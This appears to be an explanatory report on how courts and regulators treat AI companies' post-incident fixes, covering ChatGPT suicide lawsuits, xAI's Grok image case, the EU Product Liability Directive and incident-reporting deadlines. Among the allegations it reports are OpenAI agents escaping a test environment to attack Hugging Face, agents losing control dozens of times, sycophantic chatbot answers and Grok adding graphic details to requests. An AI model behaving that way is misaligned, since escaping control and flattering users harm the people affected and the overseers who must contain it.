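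OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer to the complaint that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI.

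A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. If OpenAI wins this point, the plaintiffs could not rely on *Ault*, and section 1151 would prevent them from using the parental controls to prove negligence.

### A fix that comes between two injuries

If a company fixes its chatbot after one user's complaint but before another user is harmed, Rule 407 doesn't exclude evidence of the fix in the second user's case. The official note on the 1997 amendment, reproduced in *2010 US Code* (2010), explains that the rule covers only changes made after the event that injured the plaintiff. Earlier changes aren't covered, even if the product was already on sale.

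Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father is now one of the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases. OpenAI introduced the parental controls after Adam Raine's death but more than six months before Mathias's, so the rules on later repairs give no reason to exclude them in the Habib case. Mathias's family could cite the controls as evidence that OpenAI already knew of a danger to teenagers, while OpenAI could cite them as evidence of care. The jury would need to know whether the controls worked, because an announced fix is poor evidence of care if the behaviour continued.

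OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after Adam Raine's death. But the update had not yet reached general users when he died, so removing it could hardly have made his death less likely. The rollback is therefore not a remedial measure in the Raine case, and it may not be relevant to the case either.

Courts also disagree about whether a change can be excluded as evidence only if the company made it in response to the plaintiff's injury. McQuillan compares two cases about medical products. In *Chlopek*, a woman lost most of a toe after continuous use of a cooling device, and the maker later added a warning against using it for more than 12 hours a day. She argued that the company had changed the label for reasons unrelated to her injury or to safety. In 2007, a federal appeal court held that the company's motive was irrelevant and upheld the exclusion of the new label.

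The second case involved a man who suffered complications from a surgical mesh. In 2021, a federal judge in Ohio refused to exclude evidence of what the mesh's makers had done later. The judge required some causal link between the injury and a later change before excluding evidence of the change, since otherwise a measure taken ten years afterwards might be excluded. McQuillan supports this approach and notes that judges can still exclude evidence that is irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial.

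For AI products, the disagreement matters when a company improves a model for its own reasons. Suppose a new model is less sycophantic mainly because engineers wanted it to be more accurate. Under the approach in *Chlopek*, a user harmed by the old model could not present the improvement as proof of a defect. Under the Ohio approach, Rule 407 might not apply, because the company wasn't responding to that harm. A fix made after public complaints falls between a fix made for unrelated reasons and one made in response to the plaintiff's harm, because the company was responding to the same kind of harm but may never have heard of the plaintiff.

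### Post-mortems and prompt changes

After a failure, a company often investigates what went wrong and writes a report, known as a post-mortem. American courts disagree about whether the rule limiting the use of later fixes as evidence also covers these reports. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Boston held that the rule protects the fix but not the analysis that precedes it. The federal appeals court that covers California had taken a broader view in a 1986 police case, when it treated an internal investigation as a remedial measure.

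The narrower view fits the wording of Rule 407 better, because finding a cause doesn't make an injury less likely until somebody acts on it. But this view may discourage honest accounts that other developers could learn from. A company might also ask its lawyers to direct the investigation, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report confidential.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes the tests the company had run and the unease of some testers, and lists changes to future launches. Under the Boston court's approach, a judge could admit the description of events before release and exclude the promised changes. The description is also more useful for judging what was foreseeable.

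*Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* contains a further exception, which makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove that defect. An email telling paying subscribers that a chatbot had given dangerous answers might qualify. A public blog post is less clearly a notice to a purchaser. In either case, a court would first have to treat the chatbot as a product.

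A change to a system prompt very probably counts as a remedial measure. Stephenson, in *Alone and Out of Excuses*, defines the term broadly to include warnings, safety precautions, repairs and design changes. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, part of a book on evidence, gives examples that include a new fence, a changed label and a railway memorandum telling staff to enforce a policy against leaving railcars within 250 feet of a crossing. A new line in a system prompt is similar to the memorandum, since it also instructs the operator of a system to behave differently.

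Rule 407 excludes evidence of a later change only if the change would have made the earlier harm less likely. To keep a prompt edit that did little from the jury, a company's lawyers may have to argue that the edit would have helped. If outside tests show that the chatbot behaves exactly as before, the plaintiff can reply that the edit was not a remedial measure, so Rule 407 doesn't apply. A judge might still exclude the edit as irrelevant, unless the plaintiff offers it to show that the company knew of the problem and only pretended to solve it.

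### England and the Asato case

*Hart* remains part of English law, and a commercial judge cited it in 2010 in a dispute over contaminated butane. English courts have less need for a rule like Rule 407 than American courts do, because judges decide nearly all English civil claims without a jury. A judge can hear about a later repair and give it little weight. Lord Justice Denning showed the same caution when he warned about hindsight in *Roe*.

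Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. In January, users had prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her, including a video showing preparations for a sexual assault. She is claiming misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). In July, she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

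The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), denies liability in a written defence dated 29 October, described in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). SpaceXSI says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining images as fictitious, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it argues in part that it did not determine what users typed. It also says she is not entitled to the order.

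Asato replied that the company had admitted to rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If the court accepts her description, the argument that users determined the content becomes much weaker. The case was still in written arguments when Claims Journal reported on it on 20 November.

Her claims don't depend on proving negligence, so the judge may not have to decide whether xAI should have foreseen the images. The January restrictions matter more to the order she wants, because they show that the company could change what Grok would produce. Journalists' later tests show why she might not accept a promise of restrictions. If the restrictions had fully worked, SpaceXSI could argue more persuasively that no order was necessary.

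The court would also have to decide what "effective and permanent" means for a model that can answer the same request differently each time. Testing could not prove that the failure rate was zero, and each new version of Grok would need testing again. A block on images of one identifiable person, like the one OpenAI introduced for Martin Luther King Jr., would be easier to define and check than a general duty to prevent abuse.

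### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union takes a different approach in Directive 2024/2853, which replaces its 1985 product liability law. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and under Article 2 it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the old law, but an update that substantially modifies a product can bring the modified version under the new one.

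Article 4 counts software as a product, and the preamble makes clear that this includes software supplied as an online service. OpenAI's main argument against strict liability in San Francisco would therefore be much less useful in the courts of Paris or Berlin. Claimants must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence.

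Article 7 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use. For a general chatbot, that use includes conversations about suicide even if the maker's terms forbid them, because the maker can reasonably expect some users to have them. Foreseeable use is a narrower question than foreseeability in negligence, since it concerns how people will use the product, not whether the developer expected the particular failure.

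Article 7 also bars courts from finding a product defective only because a better one, including an update, was already on the market or came out later. But it requires them to consider recalls and other safety interventions. A judge can therefore weigh the fact that a company withdrew a dangerous feature after two days along with the other evidence. This approach reflects the actual value of a fast fix better than Rule 407 or *Ault* does, because such a fix is some evidence but seldom strong evidence.

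Article 11 gives the manufacturer a defence if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a problem that published research had described. The defence would be very difficult for the developer of a sycophantic chatbot, because tests for sycophancy have existed since 2022. It would be more plausible for the invented voice assistant whose tone made hearing aids squeal, if no available test would have revealed the effect. Article 18 lets member states limit or remove this defence under certain conditions, so its scope may vary between countries.

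The defence depends on the state of knowledge at release and afterwards while the manufacturer still controls the product. A company that hosts its own model usually keeps that control. If a fault was undiscoverable in March but users described it clearly in May, the defence could cover an injury in April and fail for one in June. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep a product safe. How long a company takes to fix a fault effectively after first notice could therefore decide which injured users receive compensation.

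Written records should also become easier to obtain. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, although the company can rebut this. An AI developer that cannot produce its pre-release test results may therefore have to prove that its product was safe.

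The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It could cover a claim like the Raines' if the product and the events were recent enough. It generally would not cover a claim like Asato's, even in an EU country, because its preamble excludes invasions of privacy that cause none of these kinds of damage. Someone in her position would need to use privacy or data protection law instead.

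## How regulators can use the timing of fixes

A regulator can use the date of a fix in more ways than a court can when deciding one person's claim. If a law sets a deadline for reporting or repairing a fault, a company that misses it has broken the law, whether or not it could have foreseen the fault. A fix can also prompt a regulator to demand the company's records. Most ambitiously, a regulator might treat a quick fix as proof that the company tested too little before release.

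Deadlines already exist for cars and for a narrow set of AI incidents, and many regulators can demand records. None of the laws described below treats the speed of a fix as proof of poor testing. But EU and British law require some companies to assess risks before they launch a feature, and a regulator can enforce that duty without considering how quickly a company fixed a problem.

### Late recalls of cars

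An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must then notify owners and repair their cars free of charge. A carmaker that misses the deadline is at fault for the delay even if no reasonable engineer could have foreseen the defect.

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) models, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM had heard of cars stalling because of this by 2004. A committee of executives decided on a recall on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, exactly five working days later. GM met the deadline if it ran from the committee's decision. But a federal court had held in 1983 that a carmaker can't escape its duties by declining to reach a conclusion about a defect,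 and NHTSA did not accept that decision as the starting point.

In a consent order of 16 May 2014, GM admitted that it had reported the defect late and agreed to pay $35 million, which was the maximum penalty at the time and about two hours of the company's revenue. Congress raised the maximum to $105 million in 2015. In September 2015, GM also agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors said some of its staff had known since the spring of 2012 that the faulty switch could disable the airbags.

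GM had also made a quiet fix years earlier, in April 2006, when one of its engineers approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Newer cars got the stronger switch, but GM didn't tell owners of older cars, and the unchanged number later confused people investigating the crashes. If the law had punished GM only for repairing cars slowly, the 2006 change might have counted in its favour.

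Recall law would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a car. An engine that cuts out on a motorway is clearly defective, but while a company's staff are still debating whether a model is too flattering, the company can say it has not yet found a defect. Investigators could also take an old switch out of a Cobalt in 2013 and measure it, whereas the public can no longer see a faulty hosted model once the company replaces it.

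### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

The new deadlines for AI developers also mostly concern reports.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | Voluntary; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |
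| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines for the first report. Companies that sign the code also promise an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines.

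California's law covers fewer kinds of harm. A developer must report deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and any model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. These definitions would not have required OpenAI to report GPT-4o's flattery or xAI to report Grok's altered photographs. The EU code might have covered the flattery as serious harm to mental health and the photographs as a breach of fundamental rights, if the companies had reasonable grounds to suspect that their models were involved.

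These deadlines generally start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, which favours developers that monitor their systems less closely. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

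If the allegation is right, a clock that starts at awareness would leave out the weeks in which OpenAI could have prevented the attack. The 1983 ruling about GM closes this gap for cars, and New York's legislators tried to close it for AI. In the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, the 72 hours also begin when a developer learns facts that would make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred.

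Duties to act by a deadline are rarer. Since 19 May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered could use this law to get the picture off X. But the law deals with each picture separately, so X could meet every deadline while Grok kept making new pictures.

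Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to have systems designed to minimise the time illegal content stays up, and to take it down swiftly once they know about it, but it doesn't set a fixed number of hours for removal. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X was reviewing users' reports of suspected hate and terror content more quickly, but that Ofcom, which enforces the Act, still had concerns about how effectively X took illegal content down.

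### What 42 attorneys general asked for

American states came closest to proposing a general deadline for chatbots in a letter to 13 AI companies on 9 December 2025. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the signatories, who included officials from the District of Columbia and several territories. They were worried about sycophantic answers and "delusional" ones, meaning answers that are false or likely to mislead, including when a chatbot presents itself as human.

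The Attorneys General (2025) asked the companies to test models for such answers before release, and to commit to publishing the results before each rollout. They wanted independent researchers to be able to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked for proven recall procedures in case a company could not stop the dangerous answers.

They asked each company to publish how long it takes to detect and respond to harmful answers, keep a public log of incidents, and describe the specific changes it made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation. They gave "response within 24 hours for high-risk outputs" as an example of a target, but didn't define a response or state when the 24 hours begin. A company could therefore claim to have met the target by acknowledging a complaint within a day, or by starting to count only when its own staff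 had confirmed the fault.

In the letter, the attorneys general argued that existing consumer protection and product laws might already require such safeguards, and they asked for a commitment by 16 January 2026. The letter created no new duties, but regulators can use it as evidence that all 13 companies had been warned about sycophancy by 9 December 2025.

In their letter, the attorneys general took part of their explanation of sycophancy from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and cited its admission that sycophancy can raise safety concerns. OpenAI had published that account voluntarily, and a company lawyer who read the letter might well advise against publishing such a detailed account again. If every company had to publish its changes, as the attorneys general proposed, a candid company would at least be no worse off than its competitors.

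### A fix as a reason to demand records

A regulator can keep investigating after a company announces a fix, as Ofcom did with Grok in January 2026. According to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X announced its wider block two days later, and Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open to get "answers into what went wrong". Ofcom treated the fix as irrelevant to whether X had obeyed the law before.

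Ofcom says that when it asks such questions, firms must by law answer accurately, completely and on time, and can expect fines if they fail. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having had no age checks and a further £30,000 for not responding to an information request. The provider had introduced age checks by then, but was still fined for the period without them.

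The smaller fine also has a weakness, because a company saves money by staying silent if it expects its records to add more than £30,000 to the main penalty. NHTSA had a similar problem with GM, which it fined $7,000 a day in April 2014 for not fully answering its questions about the ignition switch. The EU's new product liability rules give a company a stronger reason to hand over its records, because if it doesn't obey a court's disclosure order, the court must presume that the product was defective.

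Regulators also need companies to keep records until they ask for them. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. American states acted much later in the case of ChatGPT. New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June 2026, more than 13 months after the GPT-4o rollback, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena covers records about sycophancy, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and its treatment of children and older people. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, connects the demand for records about sycophancy to the GPT-4o update.

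If that reading is right, a quick fix and OpenAI's public explanation of it helped prompt the demand, which is a sensible use of both. But the power to demand records achieves little if a company resists. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

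### Duties to assess a feature before launch

A regulator can often show that a company prepared badly for a launch by relying on the company's legal duty to assess risks beforehand, without mentioning the later fix. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks of their services every year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reassess the risks from illegal content before making any significant change to their design or operation.

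Both duties were in force when X introduced Grok's photo editing at the end of December 2025. A tool that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph in public seems to qualify as a significant change. The regulator then only has to check whether X had a written assessment of the feature dated before the launch. If X didn't, it broke the rule, and would have done so even if Grok had never made a harmful picture.

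SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) confirms that Ofcom is checking for such an assessment. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026 and is checking whether X did the assessment required by EU law.

Neither regulator has reached a decision after more than ten months, whereas X made its first change six days after its safety team responded to the complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, describes an open investigation with no provisional findings yet. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a critical test of whether the EU can enforce its law.

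The two laws differ in how they cover AI products. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI, the company that built Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that this breached EU law for all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as another company's product.

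A company can also complete an assessment without learning anything from it. X, for example, assessed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform. In one report, it called this a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that its controls were managing the risk. Vergnolle notes that the reports dealt mostly with checking users' ages and limiting children's access, which does nothing to stop an adult from altering a child's photograph. Regulators could make such assessments more useful by asking for test results. If a developer sent its tool 1,000 requests to undress a person in a photograph and the tool complied with 900, the developer would find it much harder to describe the risk as low.

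Successive assessments can show what a company knew and when. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* set out a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission points out that Meta had identified the risk, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Those reports are dated evidence, in Meta's own words, that the company knew of a hazard and made little progress against it. The findings are preliminary and Meta can reply to them, but comparing successive reports would work equally well for a chatbot.

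Outside observers have also tried to show from the public record that Grok's harms were foreseeable. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, lists events from 2022 onwards, including cuts to X's moderation staff, the antisemitic posts and the violent and sexual pictures that Grok's first image tool produced in August 2024. Branch works for Public Citizen, the group that demanded the withdrawal of Sora 2. The moderation cuts are weaker evidence because they made many kinds of harm more likely, not this one in particular. The 2024 pictures and the requests to undress women in mid-2025 are stronger evidence because they involved almost the same hazard. A regulator could show more firmly that the harms were foreseeable by using X's internal documents.

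### The lawsuits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Five of the eight had signed the December 2025 letter. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate human compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage violence or self-harm. They want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works.

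Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the states call these harms foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The second accusation may be easier to prove. The states sued under consumer protection laws, which forbid misleading statements to customers. If OpenAI's records show that it tested less than it told the public, the states wouldn't need to use the speed of its fixes as evidence.

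States will need more specific evidence that harm was foreseeable than some of what their officials have cited in public. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general quoted Sam Altman as telling Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark suggests that Altman expected some harm, but it is too general to base a test or safeguard on. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. This allegation is more promising because, if the state can produce the warnings, their dates and wording would show how much the company knew.

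OpenAI points to the protections it has added, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August 2026, it also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before then. The new version could reduce the need for a court order, but only if it works. The states doubt that it is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of its protections didn't work as intended. The August changes matter less for civil penalties, which would punish what OpenAI did earlier.

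### What companies would do in response

Any rule about the timing of fixes will change how companies behave. Suppose a regulator fined every company that fixed a fault within a week, on the theory that such an easy fix should have been made before release. A company that could repair its image generator in two days would avoid the fine by waiting until the eighth day. If the generator made 1,000 harmful pictures a day, the rule would cause 6,000 more.

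The company might also fix the fault immediately and tell nobody. GM's unchanged part number shows how long a quiet fix can stay hidden, even in a physical product. A chatbot's users can't see most changes to its system prompt, so a fix there would be even easier to hide. Other developers would then lose the chance to learn about the fault, and earlier victims might never find out that the company had known what was harming them.

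Rewarding speed has the opposite drawback. A company that wants to record a short response time will release the quickest fix, usually a list of blocked words. Microsoft blocked several of the phrases reported to produce disturbing pictures in Copilot Designer within two days, but at least one other reported prompt still worked. A regulator that graded companies by their first response would have rated Microsoft very highly.

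The date from which regulators measure the time to a fix also creates incentives. If they count from the first public complaint, a company can ignore private reports until the press covers the problem. Counting from the first private report lets a company avoid receiving any by not providing an address for them, and more than a third of AI vendors already have no such address.

### A fairer measure

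A better measure would be the time from a company's first notice of a fault to an effective fix. In an invented example, two companies each receive a private report on 1 March about the same fault in their image generators, and a newspaper publishes examples from both on 1 April.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | Ignored the report, then blocked five phrases on 2 April | Began building a filter in March and released it on 6 April |
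| Outsiders' tests | Rewording got round the block until a second fix on 31 May | The filter held |
| From public complaint to first fix | 1 day | 5 days |
| From first notice to effective fix | 91 days | 36 days |

Company A looks faster by the usual measure because it did nothing until the newspaper article and then did very little. Measuring from when each company was first notified of the problem to when it made an effective fix correctly ranks Company B as faster.

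A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users receives complaints about everything, so it would be unreasonable to measure the time to a fix from each one. A report should count as notice if it describes the fault specifically enough for the company's staff to reproduce it. The company should also have to provide a working address for such reports, and if it doesn't, it shouldn't be able to claim a later starting date. The attorneys general asked for something similar when they told companies to set up complaint channels and test that they work.

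Regulators can help establish when a company knew of a danger by forwarding complaints to it. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call for Enforcement Against xAI*, issued in January 2026, says the group's original warning about Grok went to the attorneys general of all 50 states, the federal prosecutors' offices and the Federal Trade Commission. Any of these offices could have forwarded the letter to xAI without finding the company at fault. If one had done so in August 2025, there would have been no doubt that xAI knew of the danger more than four months before it launched photo editing on X.

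Deciding when a fix works is harder. Since no test can prove a failure rate of zero, a regulator has to state what rate it will accept, with a lower rate for worse harms. It also has to state how many reworded versions of the original request, and how many harmless requests, testers must send. Outsiders may not be allowed to test for some harms. Asking a model for sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and in November 2025 the British government proposed a law to let authorised testers make such requests.

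Regulators should stop counting the time a company takes to fix a fault for as long as a temporary measure works. Google would have received credit for switching off Gemini's pictures of people, since this stopped the inaccurate ones. If a company restores the feature and the fault comes back, the count should resume from where it stopped. This rule removes any reason to leave a dangerous feature running while engineers build something better.

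### Protecting repairs without excusing the fault

To keep companies from delaying or hiding fixes, a regulator could promise not to use a prompt repair as evidence against them. American courts already have such a rule for negligence cases. US aviation rules go further. If pilots unintentionally break a flight rule and report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licences. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Those limits would suit AI companies as well, since a company that left a known fault in place to attract users should not escape a penalty by reporting it promptly after newspapers noticed it.

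Ofcom has already rewarded one quick fix by X. During the Grok investigation, it found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. When Ofcom raised this with X, the company made changes immediately. Ofcom then decided to stop pursuing X's duties to protect children for the time being and concentrate on illegal content. This spared Ofcom some work and gave other companies a reason to cooperate.

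But Ofcom made no findings on that part of the case, so the public doesn't know how long the gap in the age checks had existed, or whether X could have found it with a simple test. A regulator could offer the same leniency on condition that the company publishes those facts. Ofcom's pressure on Snapchat had a more lasting result. Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks* reports that it led the company to overhaul its assessment of the risks from illegal content, which may also help Snapchat find future faults.

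### Using a fast fix to ask better questions

A fast fix is not enough to prove that a company tested badly, but a regulator needs much less evidence to ask for records than to impose a fine. However, a rule that demanded test records whenever a company fixed a serious fault within, say, a week would give companies another reason to delay fixes.

It would also save the regulator little work. In the earlier illustration of 200 failures, companies fixed 160 within a week. Asking only about those would spare the regulator 40 requests but leave 10 foreseeable failures unexamined, and more companies would join the slow group once they understood the rule. It would be better to request records after every serious complaint that somebody can reproduce, including complaints that the company has ignored. The request could be short:

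1. When did anyone first report the problem, and who at the company read the report?
2. Which tests before release covered this hazard, how many requests did they include, and how many failures did they find?
3. When did somebody first propose or build the remedy, and why did the company not use it then?
4. Has the company kept a working copy of the version that caused the complaints?

The speed of the fix matters most for the third question. If a company releases a complicated filter two days after an outcry, its engineers may have built it earlier. The regulator can check when they wrote it, because software developers normally keep a dated record of every change to their code. If engineers finished the filter a month before launch and managers left it switched off, that is strong evidence that someone foresaw the harm. A filter written on the day of the outcry shows only that the engineers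 worked fast. If the records don't settle the matter, outsiders can run a retrospective test on the preserved copy.

No regulator mentioned here could apply the whole design under current law. The Commission has the broadest powers to demand records and punish missing risk assessments, but the Digital Services Act requires them only from very large platforms and search engines. Ofcom's Grok investigation excludes the company that built the model. American states can issue subpoenas and sue, but they have no general deadline for fixing a chatbot.

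Governments also have leverage as customers. Federal guidance already tells US agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them and to stop using those whose risks they can't reduce. Yet Branch found that the Department of Energy was trying out Grok at a nuclear weapons laboratory while its inventory still listed the testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". Without any new legislation, an agency that buys a chatbot could use its next contract to require the supplier to keep old versions, log reports of faults and hand over test results on request.
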